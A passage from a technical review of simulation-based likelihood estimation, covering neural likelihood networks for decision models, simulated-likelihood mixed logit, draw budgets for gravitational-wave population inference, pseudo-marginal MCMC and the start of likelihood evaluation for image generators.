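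Fengler and colleagues checked the networks on the basic drift-diffusion model, where the exact likelihood is available. With 1,024 trials per data set, the exact likelihood recovered the parameters almost perfectly. A network trained on exact likelihoods did equally well, and one trained on kernel estimates did slightly worse. The network therefore added little error, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining error to the known bias of kernel estimates. The networks also gave nearly the right uncertainty for each parameter.

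A network is reliable only within the range of its training data. Fengler and colleagues left out settings where the model almost never gives one of the answers. For the network that scores single responses, they tested only data sets in which the rarer answer made up at least 5 percent of responses. They also set a floor of −67 nats on the log density so that extremely unlikely responses would not dominate training.

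In *Flexible and efficient simulation-based inference for models of decision-making*, Boelts, Lueckmann and colleagues reduced the number of simulated responses needed for training about a millionfold. Their method, mixed neural likelihood estimation (MNLE), needs 100,000 in total, one for each parameter setting. It fits a probability distribution directly to the simulated responses, without kernel estimates. One network gives the probability of each answer, and another gives the density of the response time for that answer. The second is a normalizing flow, which stretches and bends a simple distribution into the required shape while keeping track of its density. Because neighbouring settings produce similar responses, the networks can combine information across settings, even though each has only one draw.

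Boelts and colleagues compared MNLE with LANs on 100 simulated observations, each evaluated at 1,000 parameter settings. They also used both methods to infer parameters from 100 data sets of 100 trials. The table shows how often MNLE was closer to the exact answer:

| Simulated responses used to train the LAN | Log-likelihood (squared error) | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
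| 100,000 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 100 million | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| About 100 billion | 75 of 100 | 67 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

The last result, 58 of 100, could be due to chance. On the error measure that LANs are trained to minimise, the largest LAN was better in 62 of 100 comparisons. MNLE also took about four times as long to evaluate. Its main advantage is that researchers can train a network for a new model themselves, without a computing cluster.

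### An error that repetition cannot reveal

A trained network returns the same estimate every time for the same inputs, so averaging repeated evaluations cannot reduce its error. Errors too small to see on a graph of the density can still add up to several nats over an experiment.

Fengler and colleagues respond to van Opheusden and colleagues' criticism that kernel estimates are biased. They argue that a network shares information between neighbouring parameter settings, which has the same effect as using more than 100,000 draws at each setting. Their graphs support this by showing the network's curve running through the middle of 100 separate kernel estimates. But the bias from smoothing is similar at neighbouring settings, so averaging many kernel estimates doesn't remove it. They have a stronger point about very improbable responses, where IBS needs early stopping or a lapse rate and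 so doesn't fully solve the problem either.

Researchers usually test a network by checking whether it recovers known parameters. This test can miss the errors that matter most for model comparison, as Holmes's mixture example shows. Boelts and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish parameter values drawn with the approximate likelihood from values drawn with the exact one. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the classifier is always right. But if a network overestimated every likelihood by the same factor, the posterior would be exactly right, so the classifier would do no better than chance even though the marginal likelihood would be wrong by that factor.

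Adding up the network's density over both answers and all response times can reveal such an error, because the total should be 1. If it is 1.01, the network may be adding about 0.01 nats to every trial's log-likelihood. The LAN that scores single responses is not constrained to give a total of 1. MNLE and the histogram network are, but their densities can still have the wrong shape.

Retraining the network from different random starting values can reveal another part of the error. Boelts and colleagues trained MNLE ten times, and five of the ten networks beat the largest LAN on the LAN's own error measure. If two such networks give log-likelihoods several nats apart for the same data, neither is precise enough to settle a close comparison. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because they could share a bias.

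The most direct way to test a model comparison method is to simulate data from each candidate model and count how often the method picks the one that generated the data. Fengler and colleagues report satisfactory first results with DIC but say the question needs much more work.

Researchers can also use the network only to find the best parameters, then estimate the log-likelihood there with new simulations. Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend using IBS to check other approximations this way. For 1,000 trials with a density of 1 per second and a 10-millisecond window, IBS takes about 160 million draws to reach a standard deviation of 1 nat. Those draws take about 13 minutes at the speed Fengler and colleagues report for the basic drift-diffusion model. If all the trials have the same stimulus, a kernel estimate with 10 million draws and a bandwidth of 10 milliseconds takes less than a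 minute and has noise of about 0.002 nats per trial.

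## Models of consumer and traveller choice fitted by simulated likelihood

Economists and transport planners often infer people's tastes from their choices of, for example, train, telephone plan or shop. Their usual model, the mixed logit, has a formula for the probability that a person makes a given choice, given their tastes. The researcher therefore only has to simulate tastes, and doesn't need simulated choices that match the observed one.

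### A choice formula averaged over tastes

In this model, person i gets from option j a utility of

U_ij = β_i x_ij + ε_ij.

Here x_ij lists the option's attributes, such as price and travel time, and β_i is the weight that person i puts on each of them. The random term ε_ij stands for everything the researcher doesn't observe. The person chooses the option with the highest utility. If the random terms follow the extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing option j for known tastes β is the logit formula:

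L_ij(β) = exp(β x_ij) / Σ_k exp(β x_ik).

Tastes differ between people, so the model gives them a distribution g, usually normal, whose means and spreads are the parameters θ. The probability of the choice is then an average over tastes:

P_ij(θ) = ∫ L_ij(β) g(β | θ) dβ.

This integral has no closed form, so the researcher draws R sets of tastes from g and averages L_ij over them.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace the mixed logit model to two 1980 studies about cars. They prove that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximise a partly random utility, as closely as desired. The theorem doesn't specify which attributes or taste distribution will achieve this.

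Suppose commuters choose between a fast and a slow train, and the fast train's advantage in utility varies between them with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A commuter with the mean advantage takes the fast train with probability 0.73, but the average probability over all commuters is 0.70. Averaging the logit formula over random draws of the advantage estimates this with a variance of 0.033 per draw. Simulating the random terms as well, and counting how often the fast train has the higher utility, has a variance of 0.21 per draw. Averaging the formula therefore needs about a sixth as many draws for the same precision.

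A person's tastes stay the same across several choices, so the product of the logit probabilities goes inside the integral. This makes the simulation harder, because only some tastes make the whole sequence of choices probable. The bias in the log-probability is about 27 times as large for a commuter who took the fast train on all ten trips as for one who took it once.

### One set of draws for the whole search

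Lerman and Manski carried out the first extensive application of simulation to choice models in 1981. They estimated choice probabilities by counting hits, the simulated choices that matched the observed one. This estimate can be zero, and it jumps whenever a change in the parameters alters a simulated choice. Averaging the logit formula over the draws gives an estimate that is always above zero and changes smoothly with the parameters.

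Maximum simulated likelihood inserts the simulated probabilities into the log-likelihood and searches for the parameters that maximise it. Train's standard textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, presents simulation as a way for researchers to handle integrals that computers cannot do. The method is still used, for example in *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (2026).

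The searches with IBS made fresh draws at every parameter setting and had to cope with the resulting noise. Choice modellers instead draw once. If a taste has mean b and spread s, they write each draw as

β_r = b + s η_r,

where η_r comes from a standard normal distribution. They keep the same η_r throughout the search and change only b and s. The simulated log-likelihood then has one fixed value at each setting, so ordinary hill-climbing algorithms work.

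The simulated log-likelihood is still noisy, because another set of draws would put its peak somewhere else. The researcher has to repeat the whole fit with new draws to see how far the peak moves. The maximum also tends to be too high, as in the searches with IBS. Bastin and Cirillo (2010), in *Reducing simulation bias in mixed logit model estimation*, call this error optimisation bias. It opposes the downward bias from the logarithm, and the two can cancel by chance, but nobody can tell when they have.

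### Why the draws must outgrow the square root of the sample

If the number of draws per person, R, is fixed, the estimates do not converge to the true parameters, however many people the data set contains. They do converge if R grows with the number of people, N. To be as good as exact maximum likelihood estimates in large samples, they also need √N/R to approach zero. *Maximum Simulated Likelihood* (2019) states this condition but notes that theory gives no guidance on how many draws to use in practice.

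The rule follows from comparing two errors. The downward bias from the logarithm is about b/R per person, where b is now half the variance of L across tastes divided by P². The simulated log-likelihood is therefore, on average,

LL(θ) − N b(θ)/R.

The bias moves the peak because b usually changes with θ. Near its peak, the exact log-likelihood is a parabola with curvature N J, where J is the information one person provides about θ. If b′ is the slope of b, the shift is

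−b′/(J R).

N cancels, so adding people does not reduce this shift. The sampling error, 1/√(N J), does shrink, so the ratio of the shift to the sampling error is proportional to √N/R. With R fixed, a shift of half a standard error with 1,000 people becomes five standard errors with 100,000. The random part of the simulation error matters less. If each person has separate draws, it is proportional to 1/√(N R), so it becomes negligible relative to the sampling error as R grows, however slowly.

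In *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods*, Chiou and Walker show how large the shift can be. They simulated 10,000 people choosing among five options, three of which belonged to one group. The only parameter was the spread of people's liking for that group, and its true value was 2.

| Draws per person | Estimated spread (standard error) | Simulated log-likelihood |
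|---|---|---|
| 10 random | 0.15 (0.06) | −16,092.6 |
| 100 random | 1.77 (0.22) | −16,071.3 |
| 1,000 random | 2.38 (0.32) | −16,053.0 |
| 10 Halton | 2.11 (0.27) | −16,059.7 |
| 100 Halton | 2.46 (0.34) | −16,049.7 |

With ten random draws, the estimated spread of tastes is badly wrong, yet its standard error is small. A wider spread makes the simulated probabilities more variable, which increases the downward bias in the log-likelihood. By the formula above, the bias at a spread of 2 lowers the log-likelihood by about 200 nats with ten draws, while allowing for differences in taste improves the fit by only about 45 nats. Maximizing the simulated log-likelihood therefore gives a spread close to zero.

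The square-root rule applies to the parameter estimates. The bias in the log-likelihood is N b/R nats, so the number of draws must grow in proportion to N to keep the bias below a fixed threshold, such as 1 nat. A researcher who follows the square-root rule could therefore still have an error that grows with N when comparing models.

Bastin and Cirillo estimate the bias from the same draws and add it back during the search, with almost no extra computation. On synthetic data, this usually removed 50 to 90 percent of the bias in the parameters when each person made one choice, and 15 to 60 percent when each made ten. In one of the smaller settings, it increased the bias by about 10 percent.

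They also used a six-week travel diary from Karlsruhe, in which people travelled by car, public transport, bicycle or on foot. With 500 draws, the estimated bias was 0.011 nats for each person's week of travel, or 7 nats over the roughly 660 weeks in that run. With 2,000 draws, the total was still about 2.5 nats. A plain logit, in which everyone has the same tastes, needs no simulation and has no such bias, so comparing the two models would put the mixed logit at a disadvantage.

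The practical effect depends on what the researcher wants to know. In a fit to 2,000 of the journeys with 2,000 draws, the predicted share of each means of transport was within one percentage point of its value with 10,000 draws. But the lower quartile of what people would pay to save an hour was 6.43 marks with 2,000 draws and 1.31 marks with 10,000. The correction reduced the 2,000-draw figure only to 4.67 marks.

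### Matching choices instead of maximising the likelihood

McFadden (1989), in *A Method of Simulated Moments for Estimation of Discrete Response Models*, proposed a method that tolerates a fixed number of draws. It looks for the parameters at which the weighted differences between observed choices and simulated probabilities add up to zero:

Σ w_ij (d_ij − P̂_ij(θ)) = 0,

where d_ij is 1 if person i chose option j and 0 otherwise, and the w_ij are weights. The simulated probability enters without a logarithm, so an unbiased P̂ causes no bias in the sum, provided the weights do not depend on the same draws. The errors then average out across people, even with one draw each.

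Simulating the choice probabilities adds variance. An observed choice with probability P has variance P(1 − P), and estimating P by the share of hits in R draws adds P(1 − P)/R. Standard errors are therefore multiplied by √(1 + 1/R), an increase of 41 percent for one draw and 5 percent for ten. Averaging the logit formula over the draws adds less variance.

The method is also harder to use. The best weights depend on how the unknown probabilities change with the parameters, and poor weights make the estimates less precise. McFadden and Train provide easily computed weights that make the method fairly efficient for mixed logit. The researcher must simulate the probability of every possible outcome, whereas maximum simulated likelihood needs only that of the observed one. If people rank six options, that means 720 probabilities per person instead of one. In small samples, the equations may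 have no solution. The method also gives no log-likelihood, so a researcher who wants AIC or BIC must still simulate one.

### Spreading the draws evenly

Random draws leave gaps and clusters, so an average over them is less precise than one over evenly spread points. Quasi-random sequences fill the gaps systematically. A Halton sequence starts from a prime number and keeps subdividing the interval from 0 to 1. With the prime 2 it begins

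1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8.

The researcher converts these numbers into normal draws with the inverse of the cumulative normal function. Each additional taste uses another prime. Large primes work badly because their sequences start by rising together. For example, the prime 17 gives 1/17, 2/17, 3/17 while 19 gives 1/19, 2/19, 3/19. Researchers therefore shuffle or scramble the sequences, or drop their first numbers. Sobol sequences avoid large primes by subdividing by halves for every taste.

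In Chiou and Walker's example, ten Halton draws gave a better log-likelihood than 100 random ones. *Quasi-random simulation of discrete choice models* (2004) compared six kinds of quasi-random points with random draws in one mixed logit application and found all six far better. *Designed Quadrature to Approximate Integrals in Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation* (2020) replaces equally weighted draws with chosen points that can have different weights.

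### How many draws applied work needs

Chiou and Walker report that most applied studies used 200 to 300 draws. The R package *logitr* (2022) and the command described in *Fitting mixed logit random regret minimization models using maximum simulated likelihood* (2023) both default to only 50 Halton draws.

Czajkowski and Budziński (2019), in *Simulation error in maximum likelihood estimation of discrete choice models*, tested different numbers of draws on a large scale. They created artificial data sets with 400, 800 or 1,200 respondents, who each made 4, 8 or 12 choices between options with 5 or 10 attributes. They fitted mixed logits using four types of draws, with 100 to 1,000,000 draws, and repeated each fit up to 1,000 times. Earlier studies had used at most 200 quasi-random draws and 10 repetitions.

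Sobol draws did best. Matching their precision in the log-likelihood takes about 1.7 times as many Halton draws or ten times as many random draws, according to an earlier talk on the study by Czajkowski and Budziński (2018). The talk also gives the number of draws, apparently Sobol draws, needed to keep the difference between two fits of the same model within a chosen limit 95 percent of the time. For the log-likelihood, the limit is 1.92 nats, the gap at which one extra parameter becomes significant at the 5 percent level in a likelihood-ratio test.

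| Respondents × choices each | Log-likelihood within 1.92 nats | Parameters within 5% | Parameters within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 4 | 173 | 1,230 | 11,321 |
| 1,200 × 4 | 444 | 652 | 5,999 |
| 400 × 12 | 814 | 1,085 | 9,994 |
| 1,200 × 12 | 2,095 | 575 | 5,296 |

Adding respondents makes the parameter estimates more precise but the log-likelihood less so, because simulation errors average out across people in the estimates and add up in the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood column may be too optimistic for model comparison. Two fits with different draws share the same downward bias, which cancels when they are compared, so the difference between their log-likelihoods is mostly simulation noise.

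The talk recommends at least 1,000 draws, but the published study calls for more than 2,000 Sobol draws in some settings with 5 attributes and more than 20,000 in some with 10. The computing time is modest. For 400 respondents with four choices each, one step of the search with 10,000 draws took a second on a 12-core processor.

*Biases in the Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation of the Mixed Logit Model* (Jumamyradov, Munkin and colleagues, 2024) reports biases that more draws may not remove. The average estimates were mostly similar with 250, 500 and 1,000 draws, which suggests that going from 250 to 1,000 does little to remove them.

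### When too few draws hide a missing answer

When the data cannot determine a parameter, the exact log-likelihood is flat in some direction, and the fitting software should fail or report an enormous standard error. Chiou and Walker found that using too few draws can hide the problem. With a single draw per person, s multiplies a known number, η times the attribute, and so acts like the coefficient of another observed attribute. The model becomes a plain logit, whose log-likelihood normally has a single peak, even where the exact log-likelihood is flat. This false peak flattens as draws are added, but it can take thousands of draws to disappear.

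One example uses the choices of 434 households among five telephone plans, two with charges per call and three with a flat rate. The model has a separate spread of tastes for each of these two groups of plans, but with only two groups, the data determine only the sum of the squared spreads.

| Draws | Spread, charge per call (standard error) | Spread, flat rate (standard error) | Log-likelihood |
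|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random | 0.81 (0.81) | 2.91 (0.94) | −472.73 |
| 5,000 random | 3.07 (1.06) | 0.24 (1.20) | −472.66 |

A researcher with the first set of draws would conclude that households differ in their liking for flat rates but not for charges per call, and a researcher with the second set would conclude the opposite. The log-likelihoods differ by only 0.07 nats, so a precise log-likelihood does not guarantee meaningful parameters. The model still appeared sound with 1,000 Halton draws, and the software detected the fault only with 2,000.

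The model can also be sound in principle but too complex for the data. When it was fitted to 3,132 DVD purchases, 200 random draws gave statistically significant differences in taste between types of shop, but with 1,000 draws the search did not converge. Chiou and Walker advise increasing the number of draws until both the estimates and their standard errors are stable. Czajkowski and Budziński found that using too few draws can make a parameter look significant when it isn't, or insignificant when it is significant.

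## How much noise an inference tolerates in gravitational-wave catalogues

Physicists detect mergers of two black holes by their gravitational waves, and use catalogues of these mergers to infer how common black holes of different masses and spins are. The latest population analysis by the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA collaboration, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), uses 259 such mergers. Its likelihood contains an integral for each merger and one for the fraction of mergers that the detectors can see, all estimated by Monte Carlo averages. The detectable fraction enters the likelihood once for every merger, so an error in it does not average out as the catalogue grows.

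### A likelihood built from averages

A signal reveals the masses and spins of its black holes only roughly. The detectors also miss most mergers, and they find heavy, nearby ones more easily, so a simple count would overstate how common heavy black holes are. The usual likelihood for N detected events allows for both problems. Heinzel and Vitale (2025), in *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference*, write it as

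L(Λ) ∝ ξ(Λ)^(−N) × p(d₁ | Λ) × … × p(d_N | Λ).

Here Λ stands for the population parameters, such as the position and width of a peak in the distribution of masses. The fraction of mergers that the detectors would find in such a population is ξ(Λ). Each event's likelihood is an integral over its unknown masses, spins and distance, written θ:

p(d_i | Λ) = ∫ p(d_i | θ) p(θ | Λ) dθ.

Researchers estimate both kinds of integral by importance sampling:

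p̂(d_i | Λ) ∝ (1/M) Σ p(θ_ij | Λ)/π(θ_ij)

ξ̂(Λ) = (1/M_inj) Σ p(θ_j | Λ)/q(θ_j).

The θ_ij are M draws from an earlier analysis of event i alone, which used the prior π. To estimate ξ, researchers draw M_inj simulated signals, called injections, from a distribution q, add them to detector noise and run the search software. The sum includes only the injections that the software finds. Researchers reuse the same draws and injections for every value of Λ.

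### Why the likelihood comes out too high

Suppose a catalogue has 100 events and ξ̂ is equally likely to be 1 percent too low or 1 percent too high. The low estimate multiplies the likelihood by 0.99^(−100), or 2.73, and the high one multiplies it by 0.37. The average is 1.55, so the likelihood is 55 percent too high on average even though ξ̂ is unbiased.

For normally distributed errors, the average factor is approximately

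exp[N(N + 1) Var(ξ̂)/(2ξ²)],

which is 1.66 for a standard deviation of 1 percent. Heinzel and Vitale correct the bias by multiplying the estimated likelihood by

exp[−N(N + 1) σ̂²/(2ξ̂²)],

where σ̂² is the variance of ξ̂, estimated from the same injections. The remaining bias shrinks with the square of the number of injections.

In the example, the correction lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.5 nats, although the uncorrected log-likelihood was only 0.005 nats too high on average (the two factors have logarithms of 1.005 and −0.995). The correction therefore makes the likelihood right on average over many sets of injections, but an analysis normally has only one set, and for a typical set the corrected log-likelihood is too low.

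Researchers disagree about how to handle the uncertainty in ξ. *Accuracy Requirements for Empirically-Measured Selection Functions* (Farr, 2019) averages over it, which raises the log-likelihood by nearly the amount that Heinzel and Vitale subtract. *Precision Requirements for Monte Carlo Sums within Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (Essick and Farr, 2022) recommends using the plain estimate, because averaging can bias the result or require more draws if it ignores how errors at nearby parameter values are related.

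The choice affects the posterior only if the noise differs between parameter values, which it often does because narrow populations tend to have noisier estimates. In a test with 100 events and few injections, Heinzel and Vitale found that the uncorrected likelihood favoured populations that were too narrow and the correction reduced this bias. The correction does not remove all the bias from the posterior, because normalising the posterior means dividing by another noisy quantity.

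### Ten times the events, a hundred times the draws

The variance of the log-likelihood is approximately

Σ Var(p̂_i)/p_i² + N² Var(ξ̂)/ξ².

The event integrals use separate draws, so their variances add. The error in log ξ̂ is the same for all N events, so it is multiplied by N and its variance by N².

Farr defines the effective number of draws as N_eff = ξ²/Var(ξ̂), which makes the detection term N²/N_eff. Keeping this term below 1 takes more than N² effective draws:

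| Events | Effective draws needed | Error allowed in the detectable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 259 | 67,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

If the injections follow the population being tested and the detectors find only a small fraction of them, the effective number is about the number found. If the detectors find 1 percent, a catalogue of 1,000 events would need 100 million injections, which gives an effective number of about 1 million.

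When the injections do not match the population, many of them contribute little to the estimate. Suppose the injected spins of each black hole are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the population's spins are concentrated around one value with a standard deviation of 0.05. The effective number of injections is then only about 18 percent of the number found, or 3 percent when the spins of both black holes follow this distribution. *Gravitational-wave hierarchical inference from population samples* (De Santi, Gerosa and Mould, 2026) lists about 1.5 million found injections for the latest catalogue. Three percent of those is about 46,000, which is too few for 259 events.

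### Only differences between parameter values matter

A log-likelihood error that is the same for every Λ leaves the posterior unchanged. Because the log-likelihood is estimated from the same injections at every Λ, nearby values of Λ have similar errors, and much of the error cancels in the difference between their log-likelihoods.

Essick and Farr use this to argue that the number of injections can grow more slowly than N². For two fixed values of Λ, the variance of the estimated difference in log-likelihood still grows as N²/M_inj. But the posterior narrows as events accumulate, and its width shrinks as 1/√N. Over such short distances the error changes almost in a straight line, so the variance of the difference is proportional to the distance squared, or 1/N. Multiplying the two gives

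N²/M_inj × 1/N = N/M_inj.

The number of injections then needs to grow only in proportion to N, and the number of draws per event can stay constant. Like the square-root rule for choice models, this scaling applies to estimating parameters, not the log-likelihood itself.

Talbot and Golomb (2023), in *Growing Pains*, tested the argument on 69 real events by analysing random subsets of different sizes. The detection part of the variance grew as N^1.6 with a simple population model and as N^1.9 with a more flexible one. A catalogue ten times as large would therefore need about 40 or 80 times as many injections, rather than the 10 times that Essick and Farr predict. One possible reason is that the uncertainty in many individual measurements is wider than the features in the population. For example, the peak near 35 solar masses seems to be only 1 to 5 solar masses wide, but the mass of a single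 black hole there is usually more uncertain than that. Heinzel and Vitale add that Essick and Farr's prediction assumes a nearly normal posterior and a population model that does not become more complex as the catalogue grows.

This cancellation helps less when comparing two different population models. Their best-fitting populations do not move closer together as events accumulate, so the variance of the difference can keep growing as N². Using the same injections for both models still cancels some of the error, unlike in the budget for comparing two planning models, where the errors were independent. *GWTC-5.0* compares two models of how the merger rate changes with distance and reports a difference of 0.35 nats in log marginal likelihood. That difference is too small to favour either model, and an error of 1 nat could easily reverse its sign.

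### Three ways to check an analysis

One check requires a minimum number of effective draws for each integral. For the detectable fraction, the usual minimum is 4N. Farr derived it by treating ξ̂ as normally distributed and calculating the posterior for the overall merger rate. This has a peak at

[N_eff − √(N_eff(N_eff − 4N))]/(2ξ̂),

which is a real number only if N_eff is at least 4N. Below that, the calculation breaks down completely. Just above it, the detection term still has a variance of N/4, which is 25 for 100 events and 250 for 1,000. For the event integrals, researchers have required at least 10, 30 or N effective draws.

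The check is still in use and does no harm when draws are plentiful. *Observational selection effects on radio pulsars are minimal for masses* (2026) reports at least 3,600 effective draws for 46 pulsars, when the check requires 184. The formula above then gives a detection term of at most 0.6, which would also satisfy a limit of 1.

A stricter check limits the variance of the whole log-likelihood. *GWTC-5.0* normally sets the limit at 1 and excludes parameter values that exceed it. The limit comes from an experiment in which Talbot and Golomb added random errors to the logarithm of a normal posterior, 100 times for each of 4,800 error patterns, and checked whether the distorted posteriors still covered the true values as often as they should. Coverage was reliable until the variance of the difference in error between two typical parameter values exceeded about 1. *GWTC-4.0* (2025), the previous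 population analysis, applies the limit to the log-likelihood itself and describes this as conservative, because errors shared between parameter values cancel in the difference.

Heinzel and Vitale propose measuring the damage to the posterior directly. Their error statistic estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost by using the estimated posterior instead of the true one. It has two parts:

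scatter = (average variance − average covariance)/(2 log 2)

bias = (variance of the bias across the posterior)/(2 log 2).

The averages are over values of Λ drawn from the posterior, and the covariance measures how much the errors at two such values vary together. If the error is the same at every Λ, the variance equals the covariance and the scatter is zero. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts nats to bits.

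They recommend a total loss of at most about 0.2 bits, based on their test cases. Shifting the mean of a normal posterior by half a standard deviation loses about that much, so the limit still allows a visible error. The statistic is also an approximation that is too low when the noise is large, and it is computed from samples of the same posterior whose accuracy is in doubt.

### A bad result that passes and a good one that fails

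Heinzel and Vitale simulated a catalogue of 1,000 detected mergers and inferred the distribution of spins with a flexible model that had ten adjustable points. The detectable fraction had more than 100,000 effective draws, 25 times the required 4,000, and every event integral had at least 10 or 30. Even so, analyses with independent sets of draws gave clearly different spin distributions, and some excluded the true one from their 90 percent range. The thresholds were too loose to prevent this, because the detection term can be as large as 10 with 100,000 effective draws, and 1,000 event integrals with 10 effective draws each can add about 100.

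For a simple model of the same 1,000 mergers, a limit of 1 on the variance of the log-likelihood would have been too strict. The model had only two free parameters, the mean and variance of the spins. With 4,000 draws per event and a billion injections, the log-likelihood had a variance of 2 to 3, but four independent analyses agreed closely and the error statistic was only about 0.05 bits. In a simpler example with 5,000 events and a bell-shaped population, the variance was about 5 and the error statistic 0.03 bits.

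The variance limit is more useful for flexible models. With 200 events and no limit, the flexible spin model had an error of 0.6 to 0.8 bits, and some analyses again excluded the truth. A limit of 1 reduced the error to about 0.25 bits. A limit of 0.5 reduced it to 0.1 bits but severely restricted the spin distributions the analysis could consider.

Heinzel and Vitale describe the variance limit as a guarantee of a reliable posterior. They prove that a limit of v keeps their error statistic below

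(v + v²/2)/log 2.

With v = 1, the bound on the error is 2.2 bits, more than ten times the paper's own recommended maximum of 0.2 bits. Guaranteeing 0.2 bits would require limiting v to about 0.13. In practice the error is usually about a tenth of the bound, so a limit of 1 works reasonably well, though the proof does not guarantee it.

Excluding parameter values with noisy likelihood estimates can also change the scientific result. Talbot and Golomb found that the peaks in mass and spin were widest when they required a minimum number of effective draws and narrowest when they did not, although the results agreed within their uncertainties. *Fortifying gravitational-wave population inference with normalizing flows* (2026) warns that a variance limit can make some hypotheses untestable. If an analysis excludes very narrow peaks because their likelihood estimates are noisy, failing to find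 such peaks is not evidence against them.

### Getting more from each injection

Drawing injections from a population closer to the real one can reduce the noise without increasing their number. In Talbot and Golomb's analysis of the 69 events, 40,000 found injections from the standard set gave an average variance of 5.1 for the difference between two posterior values. The same number from a closer population gave 1.2. Using 800,000 found injections reduced the variance to 0.5.

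De Santi and colleagues reverse the roles of the two distributions by drawing black holes from the population model and averaging the event likelihoods and detection probabilities over these draws. This lets them test black-box simulators of how stars evolve into merging black holes. The method needs a fast way to compute each event's likelihood, so they fit a mixture of 50 bell curves to the event's existing draws. On a model that both methods could handle, the results were consistent with those of the standard method. However, *Flexible Proposal Distributions for Gravitational-Wave Population Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) points out that taking more draws from such a fit does not remove errors in the fit.

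A neural network can also learn to infer the population directly from detector data, without calculating a likelihood. *End-to-End Population Inference from Gravitational-Wave Strain using Transformers* (2026) describes one that takes about a second. Its results differed from the standard method's by about as much as repeated standard analyses differed from one another, which the paper attributes mainly to noise in the detectable fraction.

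### When noisy likelihoods give the exact posterior

In other problems, researchers can make fresh draws each time they evaluate the likelihood. They can then sample from the exact posterior despite the noise, using what Andrieu and Roberts (2009) called the pseudo-marginal method.

It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo in which the sampler estimates the likelihood of the proposed parameters θ′ with fresh draws. If proposals are symmetric, it accepts them in place of the current θ with probability

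min{1, [L̂(θ′) π(θ′)]/[L̂(θ) π(θ)]}.

If the sampler rejects a proposal, it keeps the old parameters θ and their old likelihood estimate L̂. It therefore explores θ and L̂ together, with L̂ as an extra random variable. At each θ, the average of L̂ is the true likelihood, so ignoring L̂ leaves the exact posterior for θ.

The likelihood estimate must be unbiased and never negative, but its logarithm can be biased. If the noise in the log-likelihood is normal with a standard deviation of 1.2, the logarithm of an unbiased likelihood estimate is 0.72 nats too low on average, which does no harm. IBS instead gives an unbiased log-likelihood estimate, so exponentiating it gives a likelihood estimate that is too high on average, and the method would no longer be exact.

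The sampler can still get stuck on an overestimated likelihood, as Holmes found with kernel estimates. Holmes addressed this by re-estimating the current likelihood, but doing so loses the guarantee of an exact posterior. Using more draws per estimate also reduces the problem but makes each step slower.

The best compromise is easiest to calculate if every proposal comes from the true posterior, as Pitt and colleagues assumed in 2012. The table assumes normal noise and counts the cost of one estimate with a standard deviation of 1 as one unit:

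| Standard deviation of the log-likelihood (nats) | Cost per step | Steps per independent sample | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.1 | 113 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 115 | 29 |

Total computation is lowest when the noise in the log-likelihood estimate is about 0.9. Reducing the noise to 0.1 takes about 20 times as much computation, because the sampler already accepts many of its proposals at 0.9 and any further gain in acceptance is too small to offset the extra work. Letting the noise rise to 2 means each step takes less computation, but most steps are wasted.

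Real samplers reject many proposals even with an exact likelihood, so extra noise matters less. *On the efficiency of pseudo-marginal random walk Metropolis algorithms* (2013) studies samplers that take random steps through many parameters and finds that the best standard deviation for the log-likelihood estimate is about 1.8, at which the sampler accepts only 7 percent of proposals. *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2012) recommends about 1.0 if the sampler would be efficient with the exact likelihood and 1.7 if it would be inefficient. It suggests 1.2 when researchers don't know which applies, which is usually the case.

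*Large Sample Asymptotics of the Pseudo-Marginal Method* (2018) reports tests on models with 1 to 15 parameters, in which a compromise standard deviation of 1.2 for the log-likelihood estimate took at most 8 percent more computing time than the best value. The value that is best for very many parameters took almost twice as long as the best value with one parameter, but only 10 percent longer with 15. To set the noise level, a researcher can make a short preliminary run to find the centre of the posterior, then adjust the number of draws until repeated estimates there have the desired standard deviation.

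A standard deviation of 1.2 corresponds to a variance of 1.44, close to the limit of 1 in gravitational-wave analyses, but the consequences of exceeding these limits differ. Too much noise in the pseudo-marginal method means a longer run is needed. A longer run can't correct the error in a gravitational-wave analysis, because every step uses the same injections. Using new injections at each step would solve this problem, but researchers would have to run the search software on thousands of new sets of simulated signals.

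## Image generators scored by kernels, importance sampling and annealing

An image generator turns random numbers into an image. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, studied generators of handwritten digits. The larger ones draw 50 numbers, the latent variables z, from a standard normal distribution. A neural network called the decoder turns z into an image G(z) by outputting the brightness of each of its 784 pixels (28 by 28).

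A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a decoder alongside a second network. The second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the decoder learns to produce images that it misclassifies as real. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead pairs the decoder with an encoder, which takes an image and proposes latent values that could have produced it. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. GAN training doesn't aim to maximise the log-likelihood.

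### Why the score needs assumed noise

The images that a GAN can make form a surface with at most 50 dimensions inside a space of 784. A real image almost never lies exactly on that surface, so its density under the model is zero. To get a usable score, researchers assume that the generator adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) N(x; G(z), σ²) dz,

where N is the density of the noise around the image G(z). This is an integral over 50 variables, far too many to evaluate on a grid.

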